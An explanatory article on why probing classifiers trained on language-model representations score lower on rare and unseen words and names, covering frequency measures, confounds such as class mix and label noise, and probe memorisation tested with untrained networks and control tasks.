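# Why probes of language models do worse on rare and unseen words and names

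## What a probe measures and three ways an item can be new

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It represents each piece of the text as a vector, a long list of numbers. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from those vectors, such as whether a word is a noun or what a named person does for a living. The review *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to work from 2015 on simple word vectors. Probing has since become a standard way to find out what a model's internals contain. Probes often do worse on words and names that are rare or that were missing from the probe's own training data. The fault may lie in the model or in the probe, and "rare" itself needs careful definition.

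### From a name to a vector

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Common words tend to be single tokens, while an unusual surname may break into three or four fragments. Each token starts as a fixed vector from a lookup table (its embedding) and then passes through a stack of layers, 16 in the small model Llama-3.2-1B and 40 in Qwen3-14B. The vector the model computes for a token at a given layer is the token's representation at that layer.

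Layers add to the vector and don't overwrite it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), whose *Understanding AI from the Inside* surveys research on model internals, layer ℓ does this:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h′_ℓ is the vector after adding the attention term. Attention brings in information from other tokens. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, processes each token separately, and much of the factual lookup seems to happen there.

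Most current language models process text from left to right, so a token's representation can draw only on that token and the ones before it. In "Astrid Lindgren was born in", the representation at "Astrid" can't draw on the surname. The last token of the name is the first whose representation can draw on the whole name, and researchers usually probe there for facts about a person.

### Training the probe and scoring it

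Suppose the property is occupation. The researcher collects some hundreds of people with known occupations, runs each name through the model, and saves the vector h at the end of the name from one chosen layer. The model itself stays frozen. The probe is then

p = softmax(Wh + b)

W is a table of learned weights with one row per occupation, and b holds one learned offset per occupation. Multiplying a row by h and adding the offset gives that occupation a raw score. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the total of the results, which gives probabilities. Training adjusts W and b until the correct occupation gets most of the probability for the people in the training set. If the probe also does well on people outside that set, occupation is linearly readable at that layer, meaning that weighted sums of the vector's entries are enough to recover it.

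Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, ran a version of this on five models. They probed for occupation, city of birth, religion and four other attributes of 866 people, with no person in both the training and the test set. Their probe predicts the vector that the model uses to output the first token of the answer, and they rank that prediction against the whole vocabulary rather than a list of occupations. At the best layer, the mean reciprocal rank for people was 0.69. (A case counts 1 if the right token comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on.) It was already 0.44 at layer 0, before any processing. They broke the result down by attribute for Qwen3-14B, where occupation was among the harder attributes to predict and gender among the easier.

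A probe's score, such as 0.69, can't be judged without a comparison, because it depends on the probe, the model, and the training data of both. Belinkov raises the same problem with an imaginary probe that scores 87.8. The simplest comparison is a baseline that always guesses the most common answer. In the synthetic biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) built for *Physics of Language Models*, this baseline gets the first token of a birth city right 2.5% of the time, but the first token of an employer's city 14.8% of the time, because so many of the companies are in New York. A probe with 15% accuracy would therefore be well above the baseline for birth cities but barely above it for employers' cities.

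### Three counts that all pass for "frequency"

The number of times an item occurs in the probe's own training set has nothing to do with the language model. In the experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues, this number is zero for every test person, by design. Most of these people are famous, however, because the team had the model Claude compile the list and told it to prefer widely documented people and to skip anyone with a doubtful attribute. The 0.69 is therefore a score for people who are new to the probe but well known to the language model, and it is only weak evidence of how a probe would do on obscure people.

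The other two counts concern pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a large body of text. One counts the surface form, the exact string that names the item, and the other counts the entity under any name. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* by running an entity linker, a program that matches stretches of text to Wikipedia entries, over the pretraining data. Their entity frequency is the number of all linked mentions of an entity, and their surface frequency is the number of those mentions that use the exact string in question. Their dataset contains 30,560 pairings of a fact with a name under which Wikipedia files its subject. Only 4,284 met the requirement that the linker find the entity under that name at least once in the Pile, a corpus of about 300 billion tokens. Some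 of the rest will be failures of the linker, and others involve names or entities that hardly appear in the corpus.

String search is an unreliable way to count how often an entity appears in pretraining data. A search for "Buffalo" finds both the city and the Buffalo Bills football team, and it misses mentions of the Bills as "the team". Partly for this reason, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) built *LMEnt*, a pretraining corpus made from Wikipedia with every mention of an entity marked. As they retrieved more passages per entity, the precision of string search fell to as low as 27%, while that of their own method stayed above 97%. A pretraining count from string search can therefore be several times too high, or too low, depending on the name.

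### Why most items are rare

Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in the pretraining corpus of the open model OLMo-2. China has 441 million mentions and Luxembourg has 6.8 million, a 65-fold difference between two well-known countries. Many names in a corpus are far rarer than Luxembourg.

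The counts roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the item at rank r occurs about C/r times for some constant C. About C items therefore occur at least once, and about C/2 of those occur at least twice, so about half of all distinct items occur exactly once. A bigger corpus doesn't reduce this share, because new items keep appearing as old ones recur.

The reason text has this shape is less settled than the shape itself. For words, grammar and topic explain part of it. Grammar calls for "the" in text on almost any topic, while "theodolite" appears mostly in writing about surveying. For entities, the usual proposed explanation is a cumulative process. People write about what others have already written about, so each mention makes another more likely, and a few entities end up with far more mentions than those in the very long tail.

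When a probe's data is a sample of running text, common words account for most occurrences, but most of the distinct words are rare, and many words in the test portion never appear in the training portion. Accuracy averaged over occurrences mostly reflects the common words, so it can be high even when the probe does badly on rare words.

### New strings and new things

Lexical novelty means that the string is new or rare, whatever it refers to. Semantic novelty means that the thing or concept is new or rare, whatever it is called.

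Stevie Wonder's birth name, Stevland Hardaway Judkins, is a rare string for a very well-known person. Using a rare name can change a model's answer. When Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia-12B for David Guetta's occupation, it answered "DJ", but when they asked for the occupation of Jack Back, a pseudonym of Guetta's, it answered "actor". The opposite case is an obscure person with an ordinary name. *NameRank*, the measure in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) of whether models recognise particular people, adds a clause with role, employer and field to each name, because "Wei Zhang" alone could be any of a great many people. The string is common, but most people with that name barely appear in the pretraining text. An invented word such as "florbist" is new both as a string and in what it refers to.

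| Item (none of them in the probe's training set) | Surface form in pretraining | Entity or concept in pretraining | Kind of novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stevie Wonder | common | common | none |
| Stevland Hardaway Judkins | rare | common | lexical |
| a little-known Wei Zhang | common | rare | semantic |
| "florbist" | absent | absent | both |

The Wei Zhang row depends on how one counts. A string search would count mentions of everyone with that name. Nishida and colleagues' surface frequency measure would give a number close to zero, because it counts only mentions of that one person. So one paper could correctly rank him as very frequent and another as very rare.

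### Sentence, spelling, memory

A representation depends on the text and the model's weights. Information about a rare item's properties can therefore come from three sources: the surrounding sentence, the item's spelling, and what the weights store about the item, or memory.

A model can infer the part of speech of a word it has never seen. In "The florbist sold her bicycle," "florbist" is in a noun's position, and the ending "-ist" also suggests a noun, possibly for someone who practices a trade.

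A model usually has to memorize a person's birthplace because it can't work it out from the name. Allen-Zhu and Li ensured this in their synthetic data by inventing 100,000 people and drawing each person's birth city, university and other attributes at random, independently of the name. Nothing in the name "Anya Briar Forger" suggests that she was born in Princeton, so a model that gives that answer has either stored the fact or is guessing.

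Real names give away more than that. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* that a model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has the fact, or because the name sounds Swedish. When they sorted examples accordingly, exact recall relied on MLPs in the middle of the network, while guesswork and heuristics relied on late MLPs at the last token. Names can give away the answers to a large share of questions. *E-BERT* (2019) describes a filter for a well-known set of factual questions. The filter prompts the model BERT for the language in which "Jean" is a common name, does the same for "Marais", and removes the question about Jean Marais's native language if either name leads BERT to French. It removed 58% of the questions on native language in one part of the set, and 56% of those on nationality.

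The distinction between spelling and memory is not sharp. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) predicts nationality from names alone, with an accuracy of 0.817 over 99 countries, by having a model recall famous people who share the name and then counting their nationalities. This method relies on the model's memory of people other than the one being classified. The layer-0 score of 0.44 from Ravfogel and colleagues is a similar case. At that layer the vector holds only the last fragment of the name, so the score has to come from that fragment and from knowing which answers are common.

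Occupation is more like birthplace than part of speech, because a model mostly has to recall it. A sentence can supply it ("the cellist Wei Zhang"), but when the name comes first there is no earlier text to draw on, and a name's spelling is better evidence of language and gender than of occupation. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) summarises earlier work in which MLP layers add many of a subject's attributes to the vector at the subject, through a lookup that depends largely on the name and much less on the preceding text. This lookup could fail when a familiar person appears under an unfamiliar name.

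### Rival explanations of a drop

Suppose the occupation probe is 70% accurate on well-known people and 40% accurate on obscure ones. Some early probing papers would have taken the lower score to mean that the hidden state lacks the occupation. Belinkov quotes one in which low accuracy suggests the information "is not represented in the hidden state". Barez and colleagues now list that inference among the inappropriate uses of probing. The gap in accuracy has at least five possible explanations, and more than one can be true at once.

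The probe may have memorised its training items. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) found that linear probes can tell which entity a mention refers to with an F1 score (a balance of precision and recall) of around 0.9, from vectors reduced to 20 dimensions. A probe could therefore use a person's identity to predict the label. Linear probes also have enough capacity to memorise many items. The vectors in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 entries, and a linear map of that size can fit any labels to up to 4,097 points in general position. Ravfogel and colleagues trained on about 690 people. If the well-known people were also in the probe's training set, some of the 70% may come from memorising what each person does, and the drop would reflect the loss of that advantage. Control tasks, which give each word type a random label, are designed to measure this kind of memorisation.

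The vector may also lie outside the region covered by the probe's training vectors. Training fits W and b to that region, but softmax gives probabilities for any vector, including one far outside it. A probe with some rare names in its training set might be able to read the occupation.

The information may also be present but weakly encoded, or in a form that no linear map can extract. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that, for almost half of the relations, a linear map from the subject's vector matched the model's output more than 60% of the time. For others, such as the CEO of a company, the model seems to compute the answer non-linearly.

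A fact that is missing from the vector may still be stored elsewhere in the model. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave each invented person a single biography with its sentences in a fixed order, the model learned the text almost perfectly. But a probe for the employer scored about 2% until the token just before the employer's name, where it jumped to 100%. The model had stored the fact in its weights, even though the vectors near the person's name didn't contain it. With five reworded and reshuffled biographies per person, the probe scored near 100% from the first position they tested.

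Finally, the comparison may be confounded, because rare items differ from common ones in more than rarity. In the corpus that Chan and colleagues counted, mentions of a country correlate with its area at 0.62 (both on log scales), so rarely mentioned countries also tend to be small. Word frequency likewise correlates with part of speech. With people, the famous group might include many politicians and footballers, while the obscure group is spread over many occupations. Guessing occupations without the vectors would then also be less accurate for the obscure group, and the probe's score could fall even if the vectors were equally informative for both groups.

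## How far accuracy falls on rare and unseen names

Most measurements of the drop come from two tasks. In named entity recognition, a system finds the names in a text and labels each one as a person, a place or some other type. In entity typing, the system is given the name's position and only has to supply the type, sometimes a very specific one such as "ex-president". Reported drops range from a few points to about 50. Much of that spread comes from how researchers pick the rare names and from what else is different about them. Few of the systems are probes, and most are language models that researchers prompted, or fine-tuned by training the model's own weights on the task. Their results are still useful here because a drop that appears in every kind of system probably isn't caused by the probe.

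### Names missing from the training data

*Padārtha* (2026), a benchmark for named entity recognition in classical Sanskrit, counts a test name as seen if the exact string occurs in the training data. Every model found a far larger share of the seen names than of the unseen ones. The gap was widest for the fine-tuned models and a conditional random field, an older kind of statistical tagger, which suggests that they memorised names. Google's Gemini still found 55.6% to 67.2% of the unseen names.

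Gemini also did better on seen names, though it was not one of the fine-tuned models, so fine-tuning can't explain its gap. A likelier reason is that names found in both halves of a collection are also common elsewhere, including in Gemini's pretraining text. Sanskrit names also take case endings, so an exact-match rule may count a familiar name with a new case ending as unseen.

An unseen name can have familiar parts. A tagger trained on "Anna Schmidt" and "Helen Keller" should recognize "Anna Keller" fairly easily. *LLMs are Better Than You Think* (2025) therefore splits unseen names by whether they contain a token that is absent from the training data. The paper tests a method for choosing examples for a model's prompt. With GPT-4o, this method beat an earlier one on both seen and unseen names. GPT-4o's weights did not change, so "training data" here means only the pool from which the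 method drew eight examples per query.

In an older experiment that comes closer to probing, Arora, May and colleagues (2020, *Contextual Embeddings*) trained a small recurrent network to tag names from frozen BERT vectors, then trained the same network on random vectors, one per word. A random vector carries no information about a word outside the training set, so the network has to rely on the neighbouring words. On CoNLL-2003, a standard set of news articles, the BERT version scored 94.8 and the random version scored 9.1 points lower. BERT's lead was 5.0 points larger on the half of the tokens that were rarer in the training set. The frozen vectors therefore held usable information about words on which the tagger had little or no training. BERT's lead over GloVe, which gives each word one pretrained vector whatever the sentence, didn't grow in this way. Pretraining on the word itself apparently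 helped with unseen words more than BERT's ability to take in the sentence did.

### Probes on frozen decoder models

Popovič and Färber (2024), in *Embedded Named Entity Recognition using Probing Classifiers*, built a name recogniser out of two probes on a frozen left-to-right model. One reads the representation at a single layer and predicts the name's type. The other reads the attention weights, which set how much each token draws on earlier ones, and predicts where a name starts and ends. Both probes have a hidden layer, with 4,096 units in the best versions, so they can learn patterns that a linear probe can't. With GPT-2 XL, the probes scored as follows.

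| Dataset | Typing F1, given the name's position | F1 for the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 (news) | 95.5 | 85.1 |
| OntoNotes 5 (mixed genres) | 92.7 | 79.3 |
| BC5CDR (chemicals and diseases) | 98.9 | 75.1 |
| WNUT2017 (new and emerging names) | 61.1 | 35.4 |

Newer models changed little: Llama-3.2-3B scored 86.0 on CoNLL-2003 and 79.1 on OntoNotes for the whole task.

From CoNLL-2003 to WNUT2017, scores fall by 34 points on typing and by 50 on the whole task. These falls don't isolate the effect of new names, because WNUT2017 also consists of noisy social media text and has six types where CoNLL-2003 has four. The fine-tuned systems that Popovič and Färber cite for comparison use no probe, yet they also fall by 34 points, from 94.6 on CoNLL-2003 to 60.5 on WNUT2017. The chemical and disease names in BC5CDR aren't everyday words either, but the typing probe was almost always right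 on them, with only two types to choose from.

Even the last step, turning a probe's scores into a list of names, can change the size of a gap. *ToMMeR* (2025) is a detector with 274,000 parameters that uses a large language model's representations to mark anything that looks like a name, with an average recall of 92.6%. When it keeps every span above a threshold, it finds 94.8% of the names in CoNLL-2003, a news corpus, and 91.9% of the disease names in the NCBI corpus. When it can't mark overlapping spans, it finds 86.4% and 66.0%. The gap between news and medicine grows from 3 points to 20, although the detector and the representations are the same.

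### Typing by how common a phrase is on the web

For most models, only the developer can count names in the pretraining text, so Deshmukh, Umadi and colleagues (2024), in *All Entities are Not Created Equal*, used Google hits instead. They searched for the exact wording of each mention in an entity-typing dataset with more than 10,000 possible types, and sorted the mentions into four bins by number of hits. They then compared Qwen3 and Llama, each prompted with 15 worked examples, with systems trained for the task. These are the overall F1 scores for four of the systems.

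| System | Rarest bin | Second | Third | Commonest bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 39.9 | 42.1 | 43.2 | 48.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 37.4 | 39.8 | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| LITE | 45.6 | 46.4 | 47.3 | 54.2 |
| LSTM | 19.4 | 19.2 | 20.3 | 31.7 |

Accuracy for the two large language models falls about 9 points from the most common bin to the rarest. Among the Qwen3 sizes tested, larger models didn't close the gap.

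The paper concludes that pretrained models know too little about rare entities, and that systems with extra knowledge about the types are considerably more robust. The results on this dataset don't support the second claim very well. LITE, which has such knowledge, loses 8.6 points, nearly as much as Qwen3. Box4Types, which also has it, loses 12.9, and the LSTM, a small recurrent network on top of fixed word vectors, loses 12.3. Because such different systems lose similar amounts, the rare mentions are probably harder for reasons that have little to do with what a large model has stored.

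One possible reason is that the hit count measures how often a phrase appears, not how well known its referent is. A representative mention from the rarest bin is "the Baton Rouge police chief and the serial murder task force", and one from the most common bin is "the film", which refers to a different film each time. The rarest mentions average 11.6 tokens and the most common 1.2, and long phrases get few hits however famous the people in them are.

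The drop is also largest for broad types such as "person", where memory should matter least. Qwen3-32B's score on these falls from 81.2 in the most common bin to 67.2 in the rarest, while its score on the most specific types falls only from 34.4 to 31.3. If the model's main problem were missing facts about particular people, we would expect scores on the specific types to drop more, although a score of 34.4 leaves less room to fall.

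Google hits are also a rough stand-in for pretraining counts. Their rank correlation with counts in BookCorpus, part of BERT's pretraining text, is 0.58. Their correlation with the probability that Llama-3.2-1B assigns to the mention is higher, at 0.85, but that probability is a product over tokens, so long phrases score low on both measures.

In *Probing the representations of named entities in Transformer-based Language Models*, Schouten, Bloem and Vossen (2022) trained probes for named entities, one on each layer of DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. They didn't break the probes' scores down by frequency, but they did test how frequency affected the model's own performance by replacing the names in news articles with other names. The pretrained model tended to predict hidden words worse when the old and new names differed more in frequency. The correlation was 0.15 for random replacements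 and 0.19 for replacements of the same type, so the difference in frequency explained under 4% of the variance. For classifying an article's topic, the correlation was about zero.

### A test that needs no probe

Tests of the language model alone make a useful comparison, because a probe can't cause any drop in accuracy they find. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 small models pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words, few enough to count exactly how often each word appears. Each test item starts with two correct sentences, such as one about a cat sleeping on a mat and one about a boat sailing on the sea. Swapping "cat" and "boat" gives two wrong sentences. The model should assign a higher probability to the correct ones, and a guess is right half the time. One version swaps words with different meanings, another swaps forms of the same word ("sleep"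 and "sleeping"), and a third tests agreement ("this choirboy", "these choirboys").

Averaged over the three versions, accuracy fell by 21 points from the most frequent words to the rarest for models trained on 10 million words, and by 16 points for those trained on 100 million. The fall was largest on meaning, at 32 and 29 points respectively. On agreement, it was only 13 points for the models trained on 10 million words. These tests used no probe, so rare words cause models trouble even without one, mostly where a model has to know what the word means.

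Even so, accuracy on words that occurred once in pretraining, such as "greensward" and "oryx" in the larger corpus, stayed above 50%. Either the models can infer some of a word's meaning from its fragments, or they can learn something from a single encounter. Algayres and colleagues also trained models that treat each whole word as one token, so fragments could not help. On the meaning test, the model trained on 100 million words fell to chance for words seen once, but the one trained on 10 million did not. One encounter can evidently be enough, at least when a model of this size has fewer other words to learn.

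The test favors these words, however, because the team kept a meaning item only if a much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, could solve it after reading one pretraining sentence that contained the word. This excluded words whose only appearance was uninformative. Placing such a sentence before the test item also raised the small models' accuracy on the three rarest groups by about 5 points.

Accuracy on grammar tests falls even less in larger models. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) rebuilt a set of these tests with nouns, verbs and adjectives of controlled frequency. It did not change the names, so its results apply only to words. Across seven base models, accuracy was between 0.6 points (Qwen2.5-7B) and 2.6 points (Gemma-4-31B) lower with words that occur less than once in five million than with common words. The losses were concentrated in tests where the answer depends on the particular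 word, such as whether a verb can take an object.

Comparing rare-word sentences only with unaltered ones can overstate the effect of rarity. In a smaller pilot, reported in *Large Language Models Are Robust to Low-Frequency Words in Grammatical Evaluation*, White and Arase replaced words in existing test sentences. Llama-3.1-8B scored 79.7% on the original sentences, 72.5% with other common words swapped in, and 70.8% with very rare ones. Of the 8.9-point drop from the original sentences to the rare-word ones, 7.2 points came from swapping words at all, which makes sentences less natural, and 1.7 came from using rare words instead of common ones.

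### How the mix of classes can produce a drop

Suppose again that an occupation probe is 70% accurate on well-known people and 40% accurate on obscure ones. Suppose also that everyone is either a footballer or a chemist, and that the probe correctly identifies the occupation of 80% of footballers and 30% of chemists, whether or not they are famous.

| | Well-known people | Obscure people |
|---|---|---|
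| Footballers | 64 right out of 80 | 16 right out of 20 |
| Chemists | 6 right out of 20 | 24 right out of 80 |
| Everyone | 70 right out of 100 | 40 right out of 100 |

The whole 30-point drop comes from the larger share of chemists among the obscure people. Averaging the accuracies for the two classes gives (80 + 30)/2 = 55% in both groups, so the drop disappears.

Most studies of names report F1, and the same averaging doesn't work for F1 scores. A class's F1 depends on how many members of other classes the probe wrongly puts in it, which changes with the mix of classes. In this example, the average of the two F1 scores still falls from 0.55 to 0.40, even though the probe treats famous and obscure people alike.

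In *Probing Pre-trained Auto-regressive Language Models for Named Entity Typing and Recognition*, Epure and Hennequin (2022) used GPT-2 to assign types to names by scoring how natural statements such as "Anne is a person" and "Anne is a location" were. (Their "probing" means prompting, with no trained classifier.) They classed each name as memorised or unmemorised according to the probabilities GPT-2 gave its tokens. On CoNLL-2003, the average F1 over three types was 0.81 for memorised names and 0.62 for unmemorised ones.

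People were the easiest type, and they made up 35% of the memorised names but 63% of the unmemorised ones. Their larger share of the unmemorised names hides part of the drop. When each type is weighted by its number of names, the score falls from 0.81 to 0.75. The same predictions give a drop of 19 points or 5, depending on how the types are averaged.

In a second comparison, Epure and Hennequin kept the class mix even by taking 10,000 names of each of four types from DBpedia, a database derived from Wikipedia. F1 still fell, and it fell more for unfamiliar words than for unfamiliar combinations of familiar words. It dropped from 0.78 to 0.58 when the individual words were unfamiliar to GPT-2, and from 0.77 to 0.70 when the words did not follow one another predictably.

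### Context, ambiguity and bad labels

The text around rare and common names can differ too. News stories tend to introduce obscure people with a description, which makes some rare names easier to label. In "Left fielder Carl Crawford", a mention from the second-rarest bin in the Google experiment, the description gives the answer. However, a description helps a probe on a left-to-right model only if it comes before the name. In "Harry Potter is a book title", Popovič and Färber's probe labels Harry Potter a person because the word "book" comes after the name.

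Epure and Hennequin kept the sentences of WNUT2017 and changed only the names, so the differences in accuracy can't come from the sentences. GPT-2's F1 for finding familiar names such as "Toronto" averaged 0.73 over six types of name. With random strings such as "xgwqicng", it averaged 0.57. These strings don't look like real names, so the gap is probably larger than it would be for real names that happen to be rare.

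Ambiguity mostly hurts common names. "Washington" appears in the CoNLL-2003 training data as a person, a place and an organisation, while a name that never appears there has no competing labels. The test set of *Padārtha* contains 1,227 mentions whose correct label differs from the usual label for that string. The fine-tuned models gave a wrong label to 27.4% to 32.6% of these mentions, at least as many as they labelled correctly. Leaving such mentions out would probably widen the gap between seen and unseen names.

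Errors in the reference labels, by contrast, can make the drop look larger than it is. Suppose a probe is right about 80% of people in both groups, but the reference list is wrong about 5% of the famous people and 15% of the obscure ones. If the probe's answer almost never matches a wrong label, its measured accuracy will be 76% for the famous and 68% for the obscure. Schouten and colleagues used another DistilBERT model to mark the names in their news articles, and such a tagger may well make more mistakes on rare names.

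Groups of rare or unseen words and names are also often small. The lowest score for an entity type in the CoNLL-2003 comparison, 0.37 for unmemorised locations, is based on 80 names. Algayres and colleagues sorted an existing grammar benchmark by word frequency. For one kind of agreement, they found 13 pairs containing words absent from the 100-million-word corpus and 6,290 containing words that occurred at least 512 times.

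### Which frequency each study measured

| Study | What makes an item rare or unseen | Where the count comes from |
|---|---|---|
| *Padārtha* | exact string absent | task training data |
| *LLMs are Better Than You Think* | name or token absent | pool of prompt examples |
| Arora and colleagues | few occurrences of the token | tagger's training data |
| Popovič and Färber | dataset of new names | no count |
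| Schouten and colleagues | few mentions of the name | their own news collection |
| Deshmukh and colleagues | few Google hits for the phrase | estimate of pretraining |
| Epure and Hennequin | low token probabilities | inferred from GPT-2 itself |
| Algayres and colleagues | few occurrences of the word | exact pretraining count |
| White and Arase | low frequency in general English | estimate of pretraining |

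None of these studies reports how often each name appears in both the probe's training data and the language model's pretraining text. Names missing from a tagger's training data are usually rarer in pretraining text too, so the gap between seen and unseen names combines the effects of both. Exact counts are available for entities in the Wikipedia corpus of Gottesman and colleagues, where 993,000 entities have exactly one hyperlink pointing to them and 13,000 have more than a thousand. Both groups are large enough to use as test sets.

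## Probes that memorise words

A probe can label a word correctly by using the vector only to identify the word. If "theodolite" was labelled a noun in the probe's training data, the probe can learn to output "noun" whenever the vector identifies that word. This works only for words in the training data, so a probe that relies on it will do worse on unseen words even if the model represents seen and unseen words equally well.

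### How a linear probe can hold a list of words

The simplest case is a static embedding, where a word has the same vector in every sentence. Suppose these vectors have length one and point in unrelated directions, as they roughly do in an untrained model. With 4,096 entries per vector, the dot product of two different words is typically about 1/64 in size. A probe could use the sum of the vectors for 100 nouns in the training set as its row of weights for "noun". Each of those nouns would score close to 1 on this row, because its own vector contributes exactly 1 and the other 99 together add or subtract about 0.16. A verb would score close to 0, so the row works like a list of those 100 nouns.

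A noun that isn't on the list scores close to 0 on every row, so the probe's offsets determine the answer, which will usually be the most common label in the training data.

In a trained model, words with similar uses tend to have similar vectors. If the vector for "theodolite" is close to the one for "telescope", a probe that has memorised "telescope" will also give "theodolite" part of the score it gives "telescope". The same row of probe weights can memorise some words and generalise to others, and accuracy on seen words doesn't show how much it does of each.

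After the embedding layer, a word's vector depends on the sentence around it, which makes it harder for a probe to memorise a label for each word. The probe can still do so wherever the word's identity is easy to recover from the vector. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to recover each token from its own representation in Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two text-embedding models. The probes did very well in the earliest layers and worst around the middle of the network, then partly recovered before declining again near the end. Probes on early layers therefore have the best opportunity to memorise words.

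In theory, a model's final vector always retains the word's identity. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, with probability one, a left-to-right transformer with random starting weights gives any two different prompts different final vectors, both before training and after any finite number of training steps. Their algorithm recovers the text by running the model on one candidate token after another until the vector matches. A linear probe can't do that, so the proof leaves open whether the word's identity is linearly readable.

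### How overall accuracy hides the gap

Let s be the share of word occurrences in the test set whose word type also occurs in the probe's training set. Overall accuracy is then

A = s·a(seen) + (1−s)·a(unseen)

where a(seen) and a(unseen) are the accuracies on the two groups. Take two probes with s = 0.95:

| | Accuracy on seen words | Accuracy on unseen words | Overall, s = 0.95 | Overall, s = 0.5 |
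|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 98% | 60% | 96.1% | 79% |
| Probe B | 97% | 79% | 96.1% | 88% |

On an ordinary test set the two look identical, although one has a gap of 38 points and the other a gap of 18. The reason is easier to see if we rearrange the formula:

A = a(seen) − (1−s)·[a(seen) − a(unseen)]

With s = 0.95, a gap of 20 points lowers the overall figure by a single point. In running text, s is usually high.

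Researchers can report a(unseen) separately, but the unseen words in an ordinary test set are mostly rare, so the gap would also include everything else that makes rare words difficult. Several methods try to isolate the part that comes from memorisation.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

One method is to probe an untrained network. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) probed recurrent networks (LSTMs) for part of speech. They trained some of the networks on language modelling, translation and other tasks, and left others with random weights. Their probes had a hidden layer of 1,000 units, and the labelled data came from about 50,000 Wall Street Journal sentences, with 45 different tags. As a further baseline, they gave each word its most frequent tag in the training set.

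They also repeated the experiment with 10% and 1% of the probe's training data. These are the accuracies for the best language model and the better of two untrained networks:

| Training data for the probe | Language model, best layer | Language model, word vectors | Untrained network, first layer | Untrained network, word vectors | Most frequent tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.0 | 90.6 | 93.8 | 90.2 | 89.9 |
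| 10% | 96.1 | 90.2 | 90.6 | 88.3 | 88.6 |
| 1% | 94.8 | 89.7 | 74.5 | 79.5 | 81.8 |

When the probe is trained on all the data, the untrained network comes within about 3 points of the best trained one. Its word vectors are random, and a probe on them scores 90.2, almost the same as the most-frequent-tag baseline. That is what we would expect from a probe that has memorised each word's usual tag. The first layer adds 3.6 points because it mixes in the neighbouring words, so the probe can memorise combinations of words. To check that the vectors contain the information needed for this, Zhang and Bowman trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from a vector. These probes did better on untrained networks than on any of the trained ones.

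With 1% of the probe's training data, the untrained network falls below the baseline. This smaller sample contains far fewer words and even fewer combinations of words, so the network's first layer does worse than the random word vectors alone. The language model's score drops by only about 2 points.

The effect of pretraining on unseen words is especially clear with static vectors. Probe scores for trained and random word vectors differ by 0.4 points when the probe is trained on all the data and by about 10 when it is trained on 1%. Whether similar words have similar vectors hardly matters when the probe has seen nearly every word in training, but the probe relies mostly on that similarity to label words it hasn't seen. An experimenter who used only the full training set could have concluded that pretraining added almost no information about part of speech to these vectors.

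### Random labels as a test of the probe

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the trained model and made the labels random instead. Their control task for part of speech gives each word type one of the 45 tags at random and uses that tag wherever the word occurs, so "dog" might always be a preposition and "ran" always a number. They drew the tags according to how often the real ones occur, which keeps the mix of labels about the same. Since the labels follow no linguistic pattern, the probe can only learn them word by word.

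Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018 built out of LSTMs:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
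| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large multilayer probe are almost equally accurate on the real task, predicting part of speech. The linear probe memorises many of the arbitrary labels in the control task, but the multilayer probe memorises far more. Dropout switches off random entries of the vectors during training. It was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it made no useful difference to the multilayer one. Shrinking that probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy by 12.2 points on the control task and only 0.1 on the real one, so the probe evidently didn't need most of its capacity to predict part of speech.

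Control accuracy has a ceiling. If a word is missing from the training set, nothing in its vector or its sentence indicates which random tag it has, and the probe can only guess. If guesses are right with probability g, the highest accuracy it can expect is

s·1 + (1−s)·g

With s = 0.95 and g = 0.13, this is 95.7%. Hewitt and Liang's results suggest that s was about 0.95 for their data. When they put an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors, the large probe reached 95.5% on the control task, which is only possible if roughly 95% of the test words were in the training set.

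Because of this ceiling, a control task tests only memorisation of seen words. It doesn't measure accuracy on unseen words in the real task, and it can't show that the probe memorised anything there. A probe that can learn 93% of the random labels may still use a general pattern when there is one.

Selectivity can change how we interpret a comparison between layers. A linear probe scored 97.2 on ELMo's first layer, 96.6 on its second and 96.3 on the untrained network. Although the last two scores are close, selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer and 20.6 on the untrained network, because word identity was harder to read from the second layer. The probe on the second layer therefore probably got its accuracy in a different way from the probe on the untrained network.

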